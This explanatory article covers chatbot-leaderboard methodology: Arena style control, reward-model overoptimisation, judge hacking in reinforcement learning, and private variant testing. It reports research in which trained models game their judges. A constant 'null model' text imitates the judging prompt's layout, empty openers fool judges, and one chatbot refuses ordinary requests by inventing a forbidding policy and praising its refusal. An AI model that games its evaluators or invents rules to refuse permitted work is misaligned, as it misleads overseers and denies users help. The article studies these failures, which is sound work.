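Style control was probably the default by the summer of 2025. Arena's changelog begins that July and has no entry for the switch. In August, Arena announced that the search leaderboard would be an exception and default to the ordinary regression, because style affected votes differently there. In October 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed the style-controlled text ranking as the default view.

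Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much the correction changes a model's rank. The code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. The vote data released in July 2025 includes the token and formatting counts that style control needs. LMArena found that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. Chen and colleagues planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but the changelog records no such addition. The newer terms it lists are the two for converted direct chats.

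### When the longer answer is better

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and could miss other causes of a vote. Its example was a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better, but the regression shows only that longer answers win.

Suppose models A and B are compared on equal numbers of two kinds of prompt. On the first kind, A shows its working, writes twice as much as B and wins 70% of the votes because it is right more often. On the second kind, their answers are equally long and each model wins half the votes. A wins 60% overall, which gives it a lead of 70 rating points. But A is ahead only where its answers are longer, so a regression that controls for length attributes the whole lead to length and gives the two models equal scores. In the real Arena, votes on other models would also affect the length coefficient,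 so A would probably lose only part of its lead.

Scale AI's Showdown ranking also controls for loading time, which raises the same difficulty. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, and Scale AI suggested that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, it is right to remove the effect. But if models that take longer to think also give better answers, the correction penalises them for those better answers. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh.

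Estimating model strengths together with style effects removes part of the confusion between style and quality. If strong models write longer answers on every prompt, their estimated strengths can account for their wins. Liu (2026) predicted the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles from 11 surface features, without including model strengths, and word count was by far the best predictor. In battles between models with similar overall win rates, the coefficient on word count fell by 76%, so much of its apparent effect probably came from better models writing more.

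Style still mattered in those close battles. Given one winning and one losing answer picked at random, surface features predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% using the models' overall win rates. This is useful to a developer comparing two similar checkpoints, but it can't show whether the better-formatted answer was also the better answer.

### A test on French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested style control on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They fitted the regression to 137,113 votes on 116 models. They used differences in raw counts as features rather than relative differences, so their coefficients aren't comparable with the Arena's.

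The style features overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects reliably. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning when bold was the only style feature in the regression. That figure fell to 19.0% when headers, lists, emoji and code blocks were included, and to 11.0% when length and several measures of language were added. The total style correction can still be useful when its parts are uncertain, but the 11.0% isn't a reliable estimate of how much adding bold text would raise a model's odds of winning.

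A single coefficient also averages over very different situations. In a regression on formatting alone, bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning in conversations with one user message and 7.4% higher odds in longer ones. Code blocks went with higher odds on coding prompts, lower odds on writing prompts, and had no clear effect over all prompts. The task labels were rough, but it makes sense that code blocks would help with coding and not with writing.

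Style control changed some models' ranks substantially. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more believable, but they would be relying on other evidence about the models.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks to check them against something other than votes. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that covered 38 of the models, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. All of these changes could be due to chance, and the index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. The benchmarks also leave out much of what people ask chatbots for, such as help with a difficult letter. Still, if formatting had mainly been hiding differences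 in ability, the correlations should have risen.

Models that used heavier formatting on average tended to have higher uncorrected ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Voters may have rewarded the formatting itself, or better models may organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to distinguish these explanations using the votes, and recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings.

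### Features outside the list

Style control removes only the effects of the features it includes. In the French data, one of the strongest predictors was variety of vocabulary, which is not in the Arena's published lists of features. It was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length in the same regression. Varied vocabulary may reflect better writing or just more technical terms. It is almost unrelated to length, so correcting for length does not remove its effect.

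Because the regression controls for length and headers, a developer who wants a higher style-controlled score has less reason to add them, but can still gain from tone, tables or anything else the regression leaves out. Simply keeping the checkpoint with the highest style-controlled score can also select for these features. Zilinskas and colleagues warn about this incentive but have no data on whether developers have responded to it.

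A developer could also exploit the correction. Because the length coefficient is an average, short answers get the same credit on every kind of prompt. On simple factual questions, where voters may not mind a short answer, a model could write less, lose few votes and gain points in the corrected ranking.

Controlling for more features would close some of these gaps, but it would also adjust for more of what makes answers good. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for length and language as well as formatting, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The correlation with the Epoch index fell to 0.635, though that drop, too, was within the range of chance.

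In 2024, LMSYS said it planned randomised trials of length and formatting. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for arenas to run such trials. An arena could show some voters an answer with its formatting and others the same words as plain text. Length is harder to randomise, because a shorter version usually leaves something out.

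## What happens to a judge's score when a model is optimised against it

Developers estimate corrections for length and style from answers that models have already written. If they train or select models to raise the corrected score, the answers change, and the correction may no longer hold. Researchers measure this by optimising a model against one judge and checking its answers with another judge, an answer key or people.

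### Quality rises, peaks and falls

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection. The chatbot writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike reinforcement learning, this does not change the chatbot itself.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the two methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

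To measure how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the new and old chatbots give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. For best-of-n selection it depends only on $n$:

$$\text{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting chatbot's quality counts as zero, the gold score followed these curves:

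$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ reflects how strongly further optimisation offsets them. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The table shows some points on the best-of-n curve, calculated with invented constants. It uses $\alpha=1$ throughout, and the lower $\beta$ represents a better reward model.

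| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True quality, $\beta=0.25$ | True quality, $\beta=0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With the worse reward model, quality peaks when choosing from about 147 answers, and choosing from 60,000 is hardly better than choosing from four. With the better one, the peak is a quarter higher and comes at about 1,400 answers. The proxy score never falls, because adding answers can't lower the highest score among them, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady progress even after quality starts to drop.

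Reinforcement learning produces the same rise and fall, with the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. It moves the chatbot much further from its starting point for the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to tell which of the two methods has optimised harder.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers. When it had 100 to choose from, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. When it had 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge". So the gold model makes mistakes too, as does any model that researchers use to check another.

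Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as much longer ones. Normally distributed random errors can't explain the fall, because quality would then keep rising, only more slowly than the score.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and allowed higher peaks in quality. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, unlike using four times as many comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study found an explicit law for model size but not for the amount of data. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

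Overoptimisation also occurs with direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of models trained this way, as judged by GPT-4. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

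### A constant answer with a top score

People can also attack a judge on purpose. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text for every prompt. This text doesn't answer the prompt, so people should never prefer it.

The attacker in this study could query the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, but could not see the benchmarks' prompts. The team first tried persuasive texts, such as one that described itself as accurate, relevant and complete, but these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. They then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judging instruction, which confused the judge about which answers to compare. Finally, they used public prompts from another dataset to improve the text by random search, trying small changes to an added opening and keeping those that made the judge favour the text more.

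| Benchmark | Imitated layout | With random search | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control did not stop the attack because it adjusts the judge's verdicts only for length. The constant answer was also short, at about 205 tokens on Arena-Hard, where the best model's answers averaged 662. On AlpacaEval, the regression compensated for the short length by raising the score almost 10 points, much as it had raised the scores of truncated answers.

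Anyone who read a few of these answers would notice the cheating, but the team warns that a language model could write subtler versions. Even developers who don't want to cheat could train a model to exploit such weaknesses by accident.

### Drift without intent

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including responses it accepts by mistake. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model ended up writing only empty openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding them even though it had the correct answers for comparison.

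The bad answers usually look more normal than that. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school arithmetic, using judges that were given each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, changed over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
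|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points, which is about the size of the noise. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was at least partly due to the judges. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with that reward. One solution that the 7B judge wrongly accepted was correct until its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The title of *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes the same pattern.

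Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also saw drift in a stronger model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Drift can occur without training the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a model's prompt to improve the judge's verdicts on the model's reasoning. The optimiser learned to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of terms that the judge scored highly, which raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The developers had tuned the judge until it agreed with people on 80% of a small set of cases, but agreement on the full set was only 51.9%.

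### Training against a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics, which might seem harder to exploit than an overall verdict. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b to apply the rubrics. A panel of three frontier models checked the results.

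Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error was crediting an answer with a two-part criterion when it met only one part. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

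A better judge could not make up for what the rubric left out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. The team trained only one model per setting, but the panel also preferred the original model on science questions when it judged without the rubric.

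*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. That judge's score for the medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The scores moved in opposite directions, which a difference in strictness between the judges would not explain, because it would produce a steady gap.

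Testing on new prompts with the training judge would miss this. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that its reward rose on both training and held-out prompts, but also that no people or other judges checked the results. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward carried over to new problems better with a model judge than with an answer key, even though the judge was rewarding wrong answers.

### How well the defences work

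In Wang's experiments, larger Qwen2.5 judges accepted fewer wrong answers than smaller ones. But size is a poor guide when comparing judges from different model families. Late in training, a Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 47% of the smaller model's wrong answers, a Llama judge with 8 billion accepted 76%, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%.

A judge's agreement with a gold judge on existing answers also doesn't reliably predict how well it works for training. Liu and colleagues trained judges to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained chatbots against them. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers directly, with the help of rubrics, reached an agreement score of 89.7 out of 100 with the gold judge. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring reached 85.9. But chatbots trained against the larger judge eventually got worse by the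 gold judge's scores, while those trained against the smaller one kept improving. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a similar case in which a checklist judge did worse than specialised reward models on a standard test, but training against it produced better chatbots.

The reasoning judge had only appeared to succeed. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama chatbot trained against the judge and found that the chatbot refused ordinary requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added a note praising the refusal. When asked for an essay on habits for success, for example, it replied that it was not allowed to write essays. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this trick did not stop it.

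On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, this chatbot won 89.6% of comparisons, against 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It did so even though the judge was GPT-4.1 and compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. A developer who relied on both held-out judges would have reported a great success. Training had produced an attack much like the null model's, although nobody had designed one. Chatbots trained from two other base models did worse on Arena-Hard.

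Combining several judges can also fail as a defence, even though a trick that works on one might not work on the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the scores from four models on arithmetic. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still improved at first and then declined as the reward kept rising. Majority voting did not reliably stop the empty openers either.

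Kenton and colleagues had more success with a critic. The same model learned both to solve problems and to argue against its own solutions, and the judge read both sides. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with an answer key, and it stayed near its peak for many more steps. The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its critiques grew longer and it won nearly every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The experiment covered only mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake, but a poor answer to other tasks, such as writing to a grieving sister, may not contain one.

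Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. This required no extra resources. It raised the held-out judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% on science questions, and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions. But the science model trained without this defence had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping its training at that point would have gained more.

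A common alternative is to penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent overoptimisation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results on arithmetic, both with a KL penalty and with a penalty on steep gradients. The gradient penalty let a weaker judge match a stronger one used without it. These judges were given the correct answer, which made their task easier.

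Early stopping depends on knowing when quality has peaked, and developers can't tell this from the training judge's score. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or near the end. Some developers stop early as a precaution. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) used the checkpoint from step 20 to limit drift, although the judge scored another checkpoint higher. Yang and colleagues ran a held-out judge every 20 steps, which is affordable even though that judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

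Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measures how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the panel also used the rubric to score answers, so the signal can't detect faults the rubric leaves out. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

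People can provide a more independent check, but they are slow. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the original model grading them against rubrics. In early runs the plans grew much longer, so the team imposed a strict length limit. Machine-learning experts then preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of research goals. This confirmed the gain but took 225 hours of expert time.

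## Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer can optimise a model for human votes without training on them, by entering several variants in the Arena under codenames and releasing the one that scores highest. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies were doing this on a scale most users didn't know about, and argued that it distorted the ranking. Arena replied that the distortion was tiny and that testing variants helps developers find better models. The two sides were partly measuring different things. The highest of many scores is inflated by luck, which later votes correct, but it can also reflect a real preference for that variant that persists as more votes come in.

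### How the auditors counted private variants

The Arena's codenames hide who made a model, so the auditors asked the models directly. From January to March 2025, a script ran about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, asking "Who are you?" and sometimes also who had trained the model. The Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the audit should not have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the script then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

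Many of the models answered plainly. One, codenamed "kronus", identified itself 73 times as Llama, trained by Meta. About 500 more battles on the vision leaderboard, where people ask about images, revealed more variants.

| Developer | Private variants on the main leaderboard | Including the vision leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 43 |
| Google | 10 | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 | 6 |
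| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 2 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun | 1 each | 1 each |

Meta tested its variants shortly before it released Llama 4. The auditors could not identify 14 other models, with codenames such as "kiwi" and "prancer", so the variant counts for some companies may be too low. Meta's count of 27 could also be slightly too high, because seven of those variants gave four or fewer identifying replies each, and a model that another company built from Llama may also call itself Llama, as Nvidia's two variants did. Without those seven, Meta would still have had twice as many variants as Google.

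Cohere employs several of the auditors and competes on the leaderboard. It is in the table because it entered variants as experiments for the audit, and it had not tested privately before. Its staff learned of the practice after asking the Arena's organisers in November 2024 why one of Cohere's models appeared so rarely. The auditors found no private variants from academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew they could test several at once.

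They also saw signs of earlier testing in how quickly the top-ranked model changed. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT took it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took it back the next day. The auditors thought Google probably could not have done this without testing several variants in parallel. This is weaker evidence than the codenamed models, because two planned releases can also fall close together.

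Private variants also leave fewer battles for public models, because the Arena shows new models more often. On 31 January 2025, one of Google's variants, "enigma", appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the script ran.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer enters $N$ identical copies of a model. Each copy's measured score is its true score plus a random error. If a model wins about half its battles, the standard error of its strength after $n$ votes is $2/\sqrt{n}$ in the units of the Bradley-Terry regression. Converting that to Arena points gives

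$$\sigma=\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes.

The highest of $N$ independent errors lies below some value only if all $N$ of them do. For normally distributed errors, that probability is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $x$ is the value in standard errors and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating it gives the probability density of the highest error, so the expected excess in the winning score is

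$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The integral is 2.25 for 50 copies, so the best of 50 identical models will look about 14 points better than it is. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points because they use the simpler expression $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is an upper bound.

| Identical copies tested | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each | Expected excess with 1,000 votes each |
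|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 points | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 9.8 points | 16.9 points |
| 27 | 12.7 points | 22.0 points |
| 50 | 14.3 points | 24.7 points |

Ten copies already produce about two-thirds of the excess that fifty do. The excess also depends on the number of votes, and the Arena can now list a model after only 1,000.

Fresh votes remove this excess, but how quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. If a model's public score used only votes cast after its release, the expected excess would be zero from the start, though the score would be noisy at first. If the score combined 3,000 votes from the selection stage with 2,000 fresh ones, about three-fifths of the excess would remain, or 8.6 points for the best of 50 variants.

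### Real differences between variants

A developer's variants usually differ in training data, settings or random starting values, so voters may really prefer some of them. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives 3,000 votes, which gives a sampling error of about 6.3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2+6.3^2}$, or 21 points. On average, $20^2/(20^2+6.3^2)$, or 91%, of the winner's measured lead over the average variant is real.

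| Variants tested | Winner's expected lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 32 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 42 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 47 points | 43 points | 4 points |

The best of 50 different variants gains far more than the best of 50 identical copies did, but luck contributes only 4 points instead of 14. When variants differ this much, the winner usually wins because voters prefer it. Here, 43 points of the gain will remain after a million new votes.

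That doesn't make them 43 points of quality, since a variant can also win votes with longer or more agreeable answers.

Selection also complicates comparisons between developers. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer tested several variants and the other developer submitted only one. Suppose one company's variants average 1190 points and another's average 1200, both with the same 20-point spread. If the first company tests ten variants and publishes the best, its model's true score will be about 1219 on average. If the second company releases a variant without testing it, it can expect 1200. Voters do prefer the first company's model, but it would be wrong to conclude that the first company has better training methods, since the second could have done better still by testing ten variants of its own.

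### The simulations and live tests

The second version of the audit, from May 2025, estimates the gain from private testing at about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. These estimates can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected maximum. The first would require measured scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only 27. An appendix repeats the 50-point figure, so the auditors probably intended that one.

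Singh and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 abstract includes neither figure. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues still include the simulation of two competing developers and the live tests, but they don't give a point estimate for the gain either. In any case, the size of a simulated gain depends mainly on how much the variants are assumed to differ, and only Meta and Arena could know how much Meta's variants actually differed.

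For the live tests, the auditors submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in March 2025 without telling Arena they were the same. They also compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had done well on different benchmarks in Cohere's internal tests.

| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Other models between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (+19/−23) | 1052 (+21/−22) | 4 |
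| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (+29/−25) | 1059 (+18/−23) | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. If the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, roughly what 1,000 votes would give. Two copies of the same model would then differ by 12 points on average. The test shows that luck alone can move a model past several others, but it doesn't reveal a fault in the Arena's calculation.

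The intervals for the two different versions also overlap slightly, but voters probably did prefer one of them. The 38-point gap has a standard error of about 17 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. However, a single pair isn't enough to tell how much variants usually differ.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed the claim of a 100-point gain in a point-by-point reply. Its simulation, which started from real Arena data, produced an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points calculated above. Ties may explain the difference, because counting them as half a win makes scores less variable. If 30% of votes were ties, the standard error would fall from 6.3 points to 5.3, and the best of 50 would score about 12 points too high.

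Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the audit's simulation drew scores from a normal distribution instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. The May 2025 version of the audit describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, so that objection doesn't apply to that version. The note's other main objection is stronger. The simulation combined random error with real differences between variants, and the note argues that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

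Arena is right that the gain from luck is small and that fresh votes reduce it. But its 11-point estimate assumes identical variants, so it leaves out most of what a developer can gain by testing different ones. Arena considers that gain legitimate. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is depends on how reliably those preferences indicate quality.

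Arena also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and complained that the auditors had left these out. The May version includes them.

On fairness, Arena said that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more models. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The audit's script had found only six of Cohere's, but its data ended in March, a month before Arena's reply.

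Equal permission to test models is of little use to developers who don't know about it. Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, but in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. This suggests the existing policy had not made that clear.

Some of the disputed figures turned out to be compatible. Arena said the auditors had put open models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8%, when its own figure was 40.9%. In the May version of the audit, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights received 29.7%, or 38.6% together.

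Arena first responded publicly on X, saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest test result. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a developer can choose to release whichever variant scored highest. He wanted a note beside each leading model showing how many variants its developer had tested and what each one scored. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three.

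Arena accepted neither proposal, but it did offer a safeguard. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The rule would have covered Meta's 27 variants but not Google's 10, even though choosing the best of 10 inflates a score by chance, on average, more than two-thirds as much as choosing the best of 50.

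### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested, so they can't simply subtract the gain expected from luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

They start by supposing that a developer's $k$ variants are all exactly as good as a rival model. The chance that the best variant still leads by more than $t$ is

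$$P(\text{best lead}>t)=1-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(g)\,\Phi\left(\frac{t-g}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}dg$$

where scores are in units of their standard error and $r$ is the correlation between the variants' scores. The random part of the lead that all the variants share, partly because they face the same rival, is $g$, and $f(g)$ is its probability density. For a given $g$, the fraction inside the brackets determines each variant's chance of staying below $t$. Raising that chance to the power $k$ gives the probability that all of them do. The integral averages this over the possible values of $g$, and subtracting the result from one gives the probability that at least one variant leads by more than $t$.

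Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their scores are correlated. Under the range of correlations that Yang and Chen considered, 27 variants required the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. The usual one-sided 5% test requires a single model to lead by about 1.65 standard errors, but the best of 27 such variants must lead by between 2.3 and 2.8.

The correlation between variants is hard to estimate because the result depends on how it is calculated. In a family of small Qwen models, variants' answers to individual questions had a correlation of 0.90, but their overall scores had a correlation of 0.46. The overall score weighted two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of the random variation. Variants agreed much less on it than on the larger benchmark. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger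 benchmark as the random sample, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92.

If a model's answers do not vary, identical copies of it would normally get the same score on a fixed set of questions, so testing more copies would bring no advantage. In the Arena, each copy is tested on different prompts by different voters, so even identical models get different scores. With 3,000 votes for each of two models, the standard error of the lead is about 9 points. A 15-point lead would therefore pass the 5% significance test for a single variant, but the best of 27 would need about 26 points under a cautious threshold that works however the variants' scores are correlated.

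Many published leads are too small to pass an ordinary significance test, even if there were no hidden variants. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on automatically scored benchmarks. Only three of the leads were large enough to pass, and one of those would no longer be convincing if the developer had tested three or more variants.

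Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTA or Luck?* that a leaderboard exaggerates its winner's score even if nobody tests privately, because the ranking selects the highest of many noisy scores. They compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the models, and measured how far each winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that the two leaders' shared score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

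Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check it, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But it needs the results of every competing model, so it can account for luck among the 173 models on a public leaderboard but not among variants whose results only the developer and the organisers have seen.

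Yang and Chen's calculation doesn't depend on those results, but it assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance. So it doesn't cover a developer who uses one round of scores to design the next round of variants, as an automated research loop would.

### The rules in 2026

Arena kept its promise to state the rule openly. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, allows all developers to test multiple variants before release, subject to the system's constraints. The version published on 30 April 2026 and the one now on Arena's website both keep this rule, and neither sets a maximum number of variants.

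An unreleased model competes under a codename until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and removes the model from the site. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. Developers can therefore keep a disappointing score private only if they test before release.

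The safeguard against luck has changed since 2025. Any model that competed under a codename now gets a "preliminary" score after release, however many variants its developer tested. The earlier rule would not have covered Google's 10 variants. But Arena no longer says how many new votes it requires, only that there must be "enough". The policy also doesn't specify whether votes from the selection stage stay in the score. Arena can exclude old votes, and did so in July 2026, when, according to its changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

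Arena also has a rule to stop developers from testing one model and releasing another, which became a concern after Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4. A developer who wants a score listed before a model's full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

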